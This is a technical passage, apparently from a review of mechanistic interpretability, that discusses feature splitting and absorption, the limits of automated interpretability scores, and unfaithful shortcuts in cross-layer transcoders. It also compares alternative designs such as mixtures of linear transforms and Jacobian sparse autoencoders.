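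The many features for the letter P may be less harmful. Each has to respond to its context as well as to the letter, which misrepresents the original layer if that layer ignores context. But if one feature takes over from another when the context changes, and both write the same output, the transcoder's overall output still matches the layer's. The main drawback is then that readers have to understand dozens of features instead of one.

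Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar case in Gemma 3 4B, where they could compare features with neurons. Two transcoder features at layer 21 resembled the same neuron but were most active at slightly different positions in a line of text. The neuron gives a simpler account than the two features, and probably a more faithful one. Such cases were rare in the transcoder they examined. Most neurons with matching features had only a few, usually one for positive activations and one for negative.

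### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a network represents every animal with a direction $a$ and adds an orthogonal direction $b$ for birds, so a cat is $a$ and a sparrow is $a + b$. The straightforward dictionary has an animal feature that reads and writes $a$, and a bird feature that reads and writes $b$. Both are active for a sparrow.

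Training can reduce the number of active features with two changes. The bird feature writes $a + b$ instead of $b$, so it also supplies the animal direction, and the animal feature reads $a - b$, which is 1 for a cat but 0 for a sparrow. Reconstruction is still perfect for both animals, but only one feature is active for the sparrow. The change can also happen gradually. If the bird feature supplies only a fraction $\delta$ of the animal direction and the animal feature reads $a - \delta b$, reconstruction is exact at every stage, while the animal feature's activation on the sparrow falls from 1 to $1 - \delta$. A sparsity penalty can therefore push the dictionary towards absorption.

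The animal feature now means "animal, except birds", though a researcher who looked only at its strongest examples might well label it "animal". In an SAE, this is mostly a problem of simplicity and labelling, because the two features together still describe the activations correctly. But someone who checks the animal feature on a text about sparrows can wrongly conclude that the network hasn't represented them as animals.

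Absorption can also make a transcoder unfaithful. Suppose the original layer passes on $a$ and $b$ separately. If the animal direction for a sparrow weakens from 1 to 0.9, the layer's output changes from $a + b$ to $0.9a + b$. In the transcoder with absorption, the output is still $a + b$, because the bird feature doesn't respond to $a$ and the animal feature remains inactive. Removing the bird feature would also remove the sparrow's animal direction, which wouldn't happen in the original layer. As with the feature for U.S. cities except New York, the transcoder would be faithful if the layer itself worked this way.

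Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest dictionaries with a hierarchy, in which the bird feature can be active only if the animal feature is. Such a dictionary has a higher L0, but they show that its description length is always lower. The saving may be tiny. If 10 per cent of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, the hierarchy needs 0.569 bits per input and the separate features need 0.573. Description length therefore ranks the two dictionaries correctly here, but using it in training would do little to prevent absorption.

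Lindsey and colleagues consider splitting and absorption weaknesses of transcoders. Their transcoders' Jacobian alignment also seemed to get worse as they added features. This fits the idea that larger dictionaries contain more such shortcuts, although they did not test whether splitting or absorption was the cause.

### Why readable features are not enough

Because there can be thousands or millions of features, researchers often use a language model to interpret them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common version of the automated interpretability score. The language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It then uses this description to predict which new texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

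Scores depend on which texts the test uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported much lower scores when the test used only random fragments than when it included the strongest examples, though the learned features still did better than the alternatives. A description can therefore fit a feature's strongest activations but explain little about the rest, so an absorbed "animal" feature could be mistaken for an ordinary one.

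*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether good scores depend on the network having learned anything. It uses Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, it compares the trained model with versions whose weights are random. One version has random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and another is the model as it was before training. The paper also tests the trained model on meaningless input, replacing each token's representation with fresh random numbers every time the token appears.

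One study trained SAEs on trained models, random versions of those models, and a control with meaningless input. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and a judge then used the descriptions to decide whether markers in a text were around the words that had activated the feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the control were close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more clearly in the smallest models.

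A random network has no learned mechanism, but it still carries information about its input. Words and topics are sparse in ordinary text, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve or even strengthen this sparsity. An SAE could then find readable features that accurately describe both the text and, in a sense, the random network's simple computation, but these features would reveal nothing about what the model learned in training.

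The features did differ in ways the score didn't capture. Features from random models were more often active on just one word or a few words, while features from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. The experiment shows that a high average score can't establish that features from trained models reflect something the model learned, but given these differences, it doesn't show that those features are meaningless.

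In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead restricted what the SAE could learn. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and a target L0 of 20, so the two most common measures of simplicity matched the true values.

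When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of which were common. The fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. A dictionary can therefore have the right size and sparsity, and reconstruct the data fairly well, while most of its features are wrong.

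They then trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds on Gemma 2 2B. In the first restricted kind, the directions that features write stayed at their random starting values. In the second, those directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the directions that features read stayed random. The table compares the restricted SAEs with the ordinary ones.

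| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding features for known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific facts in the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score on these measures doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the restricted SAEs were not entirely random. The first and third kinds could still learn half of their weights. In the second, a direction could have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a real feature, far more than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. Some of the restricted SAEs may therefore have done well because they learned part of the right answer.

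Features' effects on the model's output may separate random features from learned ones more clearly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested an SAE with entirely random features and found that their effects on the output were uninterpretable, even in late layers. But in Korznikov and colleagues' test of changing facts, the restricted SAEs did as well as the ordinary ones. The results may differ because the restricted SAEs were partly trained, or because changing one known fact is a different task from explaining whatever effect a feature has.

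A good interpretability score isn't evidence of simplicity either. The judge assesses one feature at a time, so the score doesn't reflect how many features there are or how many do the same job. A feature for "6 + 9" is easy to describe and its activity is easy to predict, so 100 features like it could all receive excellent scores. Splitting features into more specific ones may even raise the average score. Heap and colleagues found that scores increased with model size. They suggest this is because they used larger SAEs for the larger models, and larger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier for the judge to recognise.

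## Cross-layer transcoders: shorter explanations with a different causal structure

An explanation also becomes simpler when it has fewer steps. Cross-layer transcoders considerably shorten the explanation of how a model processes a prompt, but they do so by using connections that the original network does not have. For instance, a feature that reads the residual stream at layer 3 can contribute directly to the predicted MLP output at layer 10, regardless of what the layers in between have done.

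This design is meant to handle cross-layer superposition, the idea that several consecutive layers may work like one large MLP, each adding to the same feature. If so, per-layer transcoders need a copy of the feature at each of those layers, while a cross-layer transcoder needs only one. But a cross-layer transcoder is larger, because the features at each layer write to that layer and every later one. For a 36-layer model, it has 666 sets of decoder directions, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders.

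### What the shorter graphs gain

Ameisen and colleagues compared attribution graphs from the two kinds of transcoder, each with 10 million features, and reported the following scores.

| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

All three come from the table of influence $B$ described earlier. The graph also contains error nodes, which represent the corrections to the transcoder's output. A path that reaches an error node stops there because the graph doesn't show what produced the correction.

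Average path length is the average number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, with stronger paths counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to tokens without meeting an error node. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the last two as

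$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

where $t$ is the output, $e$ runs over the tokens, $v$ runs over the features and the output itself (which has a weight of 1), and $f_v$ is the share of $v$'s input that does not come from error nodes.

Suppose the output receives 30 per cent of its input directly from a token, 50 per cent from a feature and 20 per cent from an error node. The feature receives 60 per cent of its input from tokens and 40 per cent from another error node. The replacement score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Completeness is higher, at (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5, or about 0.73, because it counts the feature's connection to the output as explained even though part of the feature's own input is not. Half of the influence that reaches the tokens takes one step and half takes two, so the average path length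 is 1.5.

A rough calculation suggests why the two transcoders differ much more on replacement than on completeness. For the per-layer transcoders, if 78 per cent of the influence avoids error nodes at each step, the share left after 3.7 steps is $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 0.40. For the cross-layer transcoder, the share is $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. Both figures are close to the reported replacement scores. With 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, the per-layer transcoders would score about 0.56, even if they were no more accurate at each step. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having fewer steps where an error can enter. A cross-layer transcoder that shortened its paths by leaving out steps the network takes would also get a higher replacement score.

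All three scores describe the transcoder's own graph, so none of them measures mechanistic faithfulness. Path length measures how many steps the graph has, and the other two measure how much of it consists of features instead of corrections. To test whether the original model takes the same steps, researchers have to change something in the model, as in the perturbation tests described earlier.

The replacement score is not a reliable guide to accuracy, and it is only meaningful alongside a measure of sparsity. Zhuo and colleagues trained four cross-layer transcoders on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. The one with the largest reconstruction error, 32.2 per cent, had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features (452 per token, against 360 or fewer for the others), which gave influence more routes through the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski point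 out that, in the extreme case, a graph built from all of a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, using 260 prompts and roughly equal numbers of parameters. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores at the same L0, although per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". They also fine-tuned transcoders together to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. This reduced the KL divergence but did not improve the replacement score.

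*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores than the original work, with replacement of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The scores aren't directly comparable because Ameisen and colleagues used a different model, and they don't establish whether a transcoder uses the same mechanisms as the original model.

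### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a shorter graph may have lost part of the mechanism. The prompt is the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", and the answer is Denmark. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, one path has seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them all with features at layer 1.

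The shorter explanation is easier to read than one with seven nodes that all mean "Copenhagen". In a long chain, the researcher also cannot trace the path back past any layer whose transcoder lacks the feature.

In the per-layer graph, however, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues concede that, to the extent that the same thing happens in the underlying model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here. They don't establish whether it does, and the loop could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

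If the loop is real, weakening the Denmark signal partway through the model should also weaken the later Copenhagen signal. In the cross-layer account, the Copenhagen signal would stay the same, because the layer-1 features have already fixed their contributions to all the later layers.

### A two-step circuit reduced to one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, removed the uncertainty about the true mechanism by setting a network's weights by hand. The network computes

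$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is 1 for true and −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1. If it is the other way round, $f$ is 1. If the two are equal, both neurons are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP has a single neuron, which checks whether both XORs are true:

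$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

All nine values have their own separate directions in the residual stream, so the network has no superposition to confuse matters.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both types reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder learned the right mechanism. Although $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ were still available in the residual stream, it gave weight only to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. It became active only when the whole expression was true.

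With enough features and enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder had no active second-layer features on any input. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they directly set the outputs of both MLPs. The other four each detected a case in which one of the XORs is false and set the matching first-layer outputs to zero.

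Both XORs are true for the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$. A feature could detect this input by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$, which is 1 for this input and 0 for the other fifteen. This formula is an illustration, not the one the transcoder learned. The table compares the network with such a feature.

| | Original network | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP's output | $e = 1$ and $h = 1$, from two neurons | $e = 1$ and $h = 1$, both from the lookup feature |
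| Second MLP's output | $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$ | $i = 1$, from the same lookup feature |
| Second MLP's output if $h$ is set to 0 between the layers | $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 0 - 1) = 0$ | $i = 1$ |

The first two rows agree exactly. The third differs because the network computes $i$ from $e$ and $h$, while the transcoder computes it from the original inputs. An attribution graph from this transcoder would show one feature between the inputs and the answer. A researcher would conclude that the network recognises the whole pattern at once, when it actually computes two XORs and then combines them.

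This transcoder would also do very well on the scores above. It would have no reconstruction error, so nothing would flow through error nodes, and its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. Its paths would be shorter than those of a correct account.

The result also makes Olah's comparison with sorting programs that have to agree after every step less reassuring. Ameisen and colleagues had similarly hoped that reconstructing every layer's output would keep their tool close to the model's mechanism. Here the transcoder reproduces the intermediate values $e$ to $h$ but doesn't use them to compute the final result. Matching every step forces two programs to use the same mechanism only if each step has to start from the result of the previous one, and features that write across layers don't have to meet that requirement.

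The experiment has only 16 inputs, and Lange and colleagues say it may not represent real models, where a lookup table could be too large to learn. If the network combined 10 XORs in the same way, the two-step method would need 21 neurons, while a one-step lookup would need 1,024 features just for the inputs that make the expression true. With 20 XORs, the lookup would need more than a million. A dictionary can therefore be too small to hold the lookup. But the sparsity penalty would still favour it, because only one lookup feature would be active at a time, compared with 11 neurons in the 10-XOR network.

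### Why training favours the shortcut

A transcoder's features have to pay for being active, so the incentive depends on how the penalty treats a feature that writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researcher chooses. The vector $W_i^{\ell}$ joins end to end the feature's decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to, and $\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert$ is its length, or norm.

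By Pythagoras' theorem, joining $N$ directions of length $w$ gives a vector of length

$$\sqrt{w^2 + w^2 + \dots + w^2} = \sqrt{N}\,w$$

Ignoring the tanh, a feature that writes equally strongly to 25 layers therefore has 5 times the penalty of a feature that writes to one layer. Twenty-five separate features, each writing to its own layer with the same strength, would have 25 times the penalty in total. Each layer added to a feature increases its penalty by less than the previous one did, so going from 24 to 25 layers adds only about 0.1 times the one-layer penalty.

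The tanh makes the difference larger, because it never exceeds 1. If $c\,w\,a$ is 0.5, a feature writing to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(0.5)$, or 0.46, and 25 such features have a total penalty of 11.6. One feature writing to all 25 layers has a penalty of $\tanh(2.5)$, or 0.99, about a twelfth as much. Once a feature is strongly active, extra decoder directions add almost nothing to its penalty.

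A transcoder that only limits the number of active features does not penalize them. Zhuo and colleagues' method may even reward them. It pools the features of all layers, ranks them by activation multiplied by the norm of the joined decoders, and keeps the highest. A feature that writes strongly to many layers has a larger norm, so it is more likely to be kept.

This lower penalty helps cross-layer transcoders work as intended. If 25 layers all add to the same feature, one feature is the better description and should get the lower penalty. But a feature that skips 24 layers of computation gets the same reduction, and the reconstruction error doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

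### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If the incentive matters in practice, cross-layer transcoders should have more active features in early layers, since those can write to the most layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active at each layer. The first layer's L0 was often more than three times that of later layers, and the late layers were especially sparse. They also trained per-layer transcoders on the summed losses of all layers, so that these could also have more active features in some layers than in others. The per-layer transcoders' L0 was similar across layers, so it is unlikely that the first layer of GPT-2 is just harder to describe.

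The pattern is less clear in Qwen3-8B-Base, where Zhuo and colleagues found that the number of active features peaked in the middle of the model, at 14.4 in layer 16 of 36. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct, measured by its error when every layer had the same number of features (correlation 0.85). The two ends of the model fit the prediction better. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features despite being easy to reconstruct. The last layer had 0.9, and the layers just before it also had few, although several were moderately hard to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. This incentive seems to affect both models, but in the larger one it competes with the need to use features on the hard layers.

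An uneven L0 across layers is weak evidence that a transcoder is unfaithful. A transcoder that correctly represented features persisting through the whole model would also have more active features in early layers, because it would represent each feature once, in the layer where it first appears.

Lange and colleagues then examined attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on prompts that included memorised texts, sentences from the internet and examples they wrote themselves. For each layer, they calculated how much of the positive contribution to the most likely next token came from features up to that layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose roughly steadily from the first layer to the last. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the positive contribution came from features in the first two layers.

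Part of this difference follows from how the graphs count contributions. In a cross-layer graph, a connection from a feature includes the feature's effects through every layer it writes to, and this measure assigns the total to the layer where the feature reads its input. Suppose a feature appears in layer 1 and ten later layers strengthen it. A per-layer graph would divide the credit among eleven layers, while a cross-layer graph would give it all to layer 1, even if it described the model's computation correctly. The two transcoders also came from different research teams, so this comparison isolates the effect of cross-layer writing less well than the GPT-2 comparison.

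### Two accounts of a software licence

The choice of transcoder can change what a researcher concludes about a model. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a common software licence, and predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

The per-layer graph has two important groups of features in late layers. One promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they single out "sell". The first group receives input from features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences, and some direct input from the words of the licence. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and legal text, and memorisation adds a correction.

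The cross-layer graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active on almost everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. This graph suggests the model looks up the memorised text and makes little use of grammar.

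To check whether the verb features were general, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of the first group and none of the second. Pushing the activations against these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a licence the researchers had made up, it similarly changed the prediction to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

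These tests are good evidence that the verb features are not just part of a memorised licence. A cross-layer transcoder could reasonably merge them into a licence feature if they were active only on that text, but they are also active on other text. However, the experiments provide more evidence about how later layers respond to a direction than about how the MLPs computed it. They also show that the features can influence the prediction, but not that the model relies on them when it recites the licence.

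Nobody knows the true mechanism in this case. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a shallow lookup. If it does, the cross-layer account would be right, and the intermediate steps in the per-layer account would not exist in the model. Lange and colleagues have also noticed that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences. They cannot yet explain this failure, which is surprising because a lookup should be the easiest thing for such a tool to represent. A memorised licence is therefore an awkward example for judging cross-layer transcoders in general.

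A similar disagreement arose over a task in which GPT-2 has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied the mechanism in 2023 without transcoders. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder and found useful features, but also differences from the earlier circuit. One feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Lindsey and colleagues think some of these features are probably narrow because of the way sparse transcoders have to represent a computation. This would be a different problem from skipping layers, and per-layer transcoders could have it too.

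### Telling one feature from several steps

Whether a cross-layer feature is a fair summary depends on whether the layers it covers work in parallel or in sequence. Lange and colleagues suggest first comparing the directions that the layers write. If an early layer and a later layer write nearly the same direction, they may be contributing to one feature. If the early layer writes a direction orthogonal to the later one's, and the later layer depends on it, the model is computing an intermediate result.

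Their stronger test breaks the connection between the layers by leaving the early layer's contribution in the residual stream but preventing the later layer from reading it. The behaviour should survive if each layer computes its part of the feature independently, and fail if the later layer depends on the intermediate result.

For example, suppose two layers both read an input $x$ and write the same direction, the first with strength $0.6x$ and the second with strength $0.4x$. Blocking the connection between them leaves the total at $x$. In the XOR network, blocking the connection means the second MLP receives zeros in place of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. It then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$ for every input, even when the expression is true.

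Removing the early layer would not distinguish the two cases as well. In the first case, the total would fall from $x$ to $0.4x$, which might change the model's answer even though the second layer doesn't depend on the first. The test therefore has to target what passes between the layers.

Chains of amplification, like the one for Copenhagen, fall in between. Suppose the first layer writes a direction with strength 1, and the second layer reads it and adds 2 more in the same direction. Judged by direction, this is one feature with a strength of 3. Blocking the connection between the layers leaves a strength of only 1. A single cross-layer feature gives the right total on ordinary text but predicts the wrong result when the connection is blocked. Whether it is an acceptable summary depends on how strictly the researcher defines faithfulness.

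Language models can also use a direct route and a multi-step route at once. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", but the graph also has paths that go straight from Dallas to Austin. Those direct paths might be a real association in the model or something the transcoder added. Removing the Texas signal from the later layers' input and measuring the remaining preference for "Austin" would show how much the model depends on the intermediate step. This experiment is harder in a language model than in the XOR network because a language model's features overlap, so removing one signal from a layer's input disturbs others.

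### Changing the penalty or the architecture

Lange and colleagues propose several remedies, none of which they had systematically tested. They consider the most promising to be summing the norms of a feature's decoders instead of taking the norm of the decoders joined into one vector. A feature that writes equally to 25 layers would then receive a penalty of 25 units instead of 5, the same as 25 separate features.

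In a reply to their work, Jakob Hansen reported trying this while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models. He saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. The decoder norms varied over a wider range, which made it harder to set the coefficient inside the tanh, and he suggested that a further penalty on the norms themselves might help.

The tanh may also be why the change did so little. In the example above, with $c\,w\,a$ equal to 0.5, the joined norm gives a penalty of $\tanh(2.5)$, or 0.99. Adding the norms separately gives $\tanh(12.5)$, or 1.00. The penalty barely rises because it was already near its maximum, while 25 separate features would still have a total penalty of 11.6. Removing the discount would require summing a separate tanh for each layer. That would also penalise features that really do extend over many layers, and it is unclear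 whether the transcoder would keep its advantage in path length. Hansen's informal trial is inconclusive, partly because the spread of L0 is only an indirect sign of faithfulness.

Another proposal is to limit how far a feature can write, for instance to five layers. In a model with 80 layers, this would reduce the number of decoder sets from 3,240 to about 400, so the transcoder would take much less compute to train. The limit would also prevent a feature in the first layer from producing the final answer directly. But it would still allow shortcuts within the five layers, so it would not help with the XOR network, which has only two layers.

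Lange and colleagues also consider penalising large differences in L0 between layers, but this could produce spurious features in a layer that does very little. Another idea is to reward features whose activations follow those of real neurons in the same layer. This would tie the transcoder more closely to the model's internal state, but could discourage features that the model spreads over many neurons.

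Lindsey and colleagues tried two designs that need less compute and might keep the benefits of cross-layer writing. One adds a direct linear path from input to output to each per-layer transcoder, so that information from early features can pass through later ones. It reduced reconstruction error but did not significantly improve replacement scores on GPT-2, though it seemed to help somewhat on a Llama model. The other is a cross-layer transcoder with some shared weights, which did no better than the ordinary kind. They judged both designs by replacement scores at a given sparsity, and a design that restored missing steps could do worse on that measure because its paths would be longer.

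## Tools designed to satisfy both criteria

A transcoder's basic unit reads one direction and writes another. Changing the transcoder's penalty or limiting how far its features write keeps this unit the same, while several newer designs change it. These designs differ in which criterion they build into the architecture or the loss, and which they leave for an evaluator to check afterwards.

### Mixtures of linear transforms

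Lindsey and colleagues replace an MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms. Each unit is a matrix with a gate that switches it on for some inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_t g_t(x)\,U_tV_t\,x, \qquad g_t(x) = \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU, so transform $t$ is active only when $x$ extends far enough in the direction $e_t$. An active transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, but a transform's output depends on the rest of $x$. One transform could rotate every point on a circle by the same angle, while a transcoder would need many features to do this. The design is partly a response to the lookup features that transcoders learned for addition.

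The training target is the MLP's output, as for a transcoder, and the sparsity penalty applies to

$$\lVert U_tV_t \rVert_F \; g_t(x)$$

which is the transform's activation multiplied by the size of its matrix. Without the size factor, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the gates and enlarging the matrices.

A mixture's Jacobian, unlike a transcoder's, can have a rank above L0. For a transform with matrix $M_t = U_tV_t$, the contribution is

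$$g_t M_t + M_t x\,(\nabla g_t)^{\top} = M_t\big(g_t I + x\,(\nabla g_t)^{\top}\big)$$

and its rank can be as high as that of $M_t$. A single active transform of rank 512 can therefore respond in 512 independent directions.

The three-input example shows what this gains. The true layer passes its inputs on unchanged, and no single transcoder feature can have a Jacobian alignment above 0.58 at the point (1, 1, 1). A single transform with the identity matrix and the gate $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ gives the right output there, and its Jacobian is

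$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with an alignment of 0.82. The mismatch comes from the gate, which opens wider when any of the inputs grows. If the third input drops to 0.5, the transform outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) instead of (1, 1, 0.5). The proportions are right and the size is wrong, so a transform can still be a shortcut, though a less damaging one.

Lindsey and colleagues trained mixtures and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The smallest mixtures had a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 than transcoders that used 1,024 times as much compute (32 times the parameters and 32 times the training steps). The largest transcoders had about 10 million features, and their performance was levelling off, although the researchers say poor tuning might be the reason.

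On the 18-layer model from the earlier circuit-tracing work, the mixtures also had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than the transcoders at the same L0, and their alignment declined less as size increased.

Comparing at equal L0 favors the mixtures. The best mixtures had 16 transforms of rank 32 for every one of rank 512, with other sizes in between, for an average rank of about 83. Ten active transforms of average rank contain about as many weights as 830 transcoder features, and the higher-rank transforms tend to be active more often. The mixtures and transcoders had matching total parameter counts, but at equal L0 a mixture uses far more of its parameters on each input. Some of the gain in alignment must come from this extra capacity, so a comparison at equal numbers of active weights would be a better test of whether transforms are the right unit.

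Transforms are also harder to understand than features. The conditions that activate them seem about as easy to interpret as those for features (one high-rank transform responds to full stops and another to Spanish text), but the effect of their matrices is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly. They found the results hard to interpret, probably because of interference weights.

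They had more success with attribution graphs, where they labelled each connection with the transforms that carried it. These graphs are somewhat more unwieldy than ordinary ones, and some of the labels explain little. Many connections pass through transforms for common words such as "is" or "Assistant". In one graph, a "France" feature activates a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, so the transform seems to add nothing. A reader also needs the SAE features to follow the graph. Mixtures improve measured faithfulness, at least to first order, but they may not make the whole account any simpler.

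### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) developed a closely related design, the Mixture of Decoders, in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. It computes

$$y = \sum_n a_n\,W_n^{\top} z, \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

where $z$ is a hidden layer as wide as the original MLP's and the gates $a_n$ are sparse. Each matrix $W_n$, called an expert, is one shared matrix $D$ with its output coordinates rescaled by the numbers in $c_n$. If none of these numbers is zero, every expert has the same rank as $D$. Sharing also makes the design affordable. For one layer of GPT-2 with 21,490 experts, separate matrices would need about 51 billion numbers, and the shared version needs about 19 million.

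Across 108 trained layers for four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, Oldfield and colleagues found that their experts balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders. The experts did about as well as the alternatives on 34 tests of whether units detect particular concepts and can steer the model's text.

Oldfield and colleagues treat accurate reconstruction as some evidence of faithfulness, which is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the mechanism matches. The design also keeps a dense part that nobody has explained. Because all the experts share $D$ and $z$, the formula reduces to

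$$y = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot \big(D^{\top} z\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The experts only rescale the output of an ordinary dense layer, whose hidden units may be as polysemantic as the original neurons. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their own low-rank matrices encourage narrower and more interpretable roles, but say that more work is needed to compare the two designs.

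### Keeping the layer and choosing the features

The method in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the original MLP and looks for features with few connections through it. If $D_{\text{in}}$ is the decoder of the SAE before the layer and $E_{\text{out}}$ the encoder of the one after it, the connections between active features are the entries of

$$K = E_{\text{out}}\,J_{\text{MLP}}\,D_{\text{in}}$$

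Suppose a layer computes $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$. With one feature per coordinate on each side, both input features affect both outputs, so all four entries of $K$ are nonzero. With input features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, each affects only one output, so two connections describe the same layer instead of four.

This builds in a kind of simplicity that L0 doesn't measure, and because $K$ goes through the network's own MLP, no separate mechanism can replace the real one. The features could still be poorly chosen, since any matrix, even a random one, has input and output directions that make all the connections one-to-one. The SAEs have less freedom than this because they must also reconstruct the activations from a few features, but sparse connections alone would be weak evidence of structure in the network.

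A control on randomly re-initialised networks addresses this worry. The method found sparser connections in trained language models than in the same models with random weights, so it seems to detect structure that comes from training. Heap and colleagues could not conclude this from automated interpretability scores. However, the control doesn't show whether a particular connection is a unit of the network's mechanism. Each connection is also a slope on one input, and the MLP that produces it remains unexplained.

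### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. In the attribution-based version of Braun and colleagues, each component $P_c$ is a full set of weights for the network, and training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

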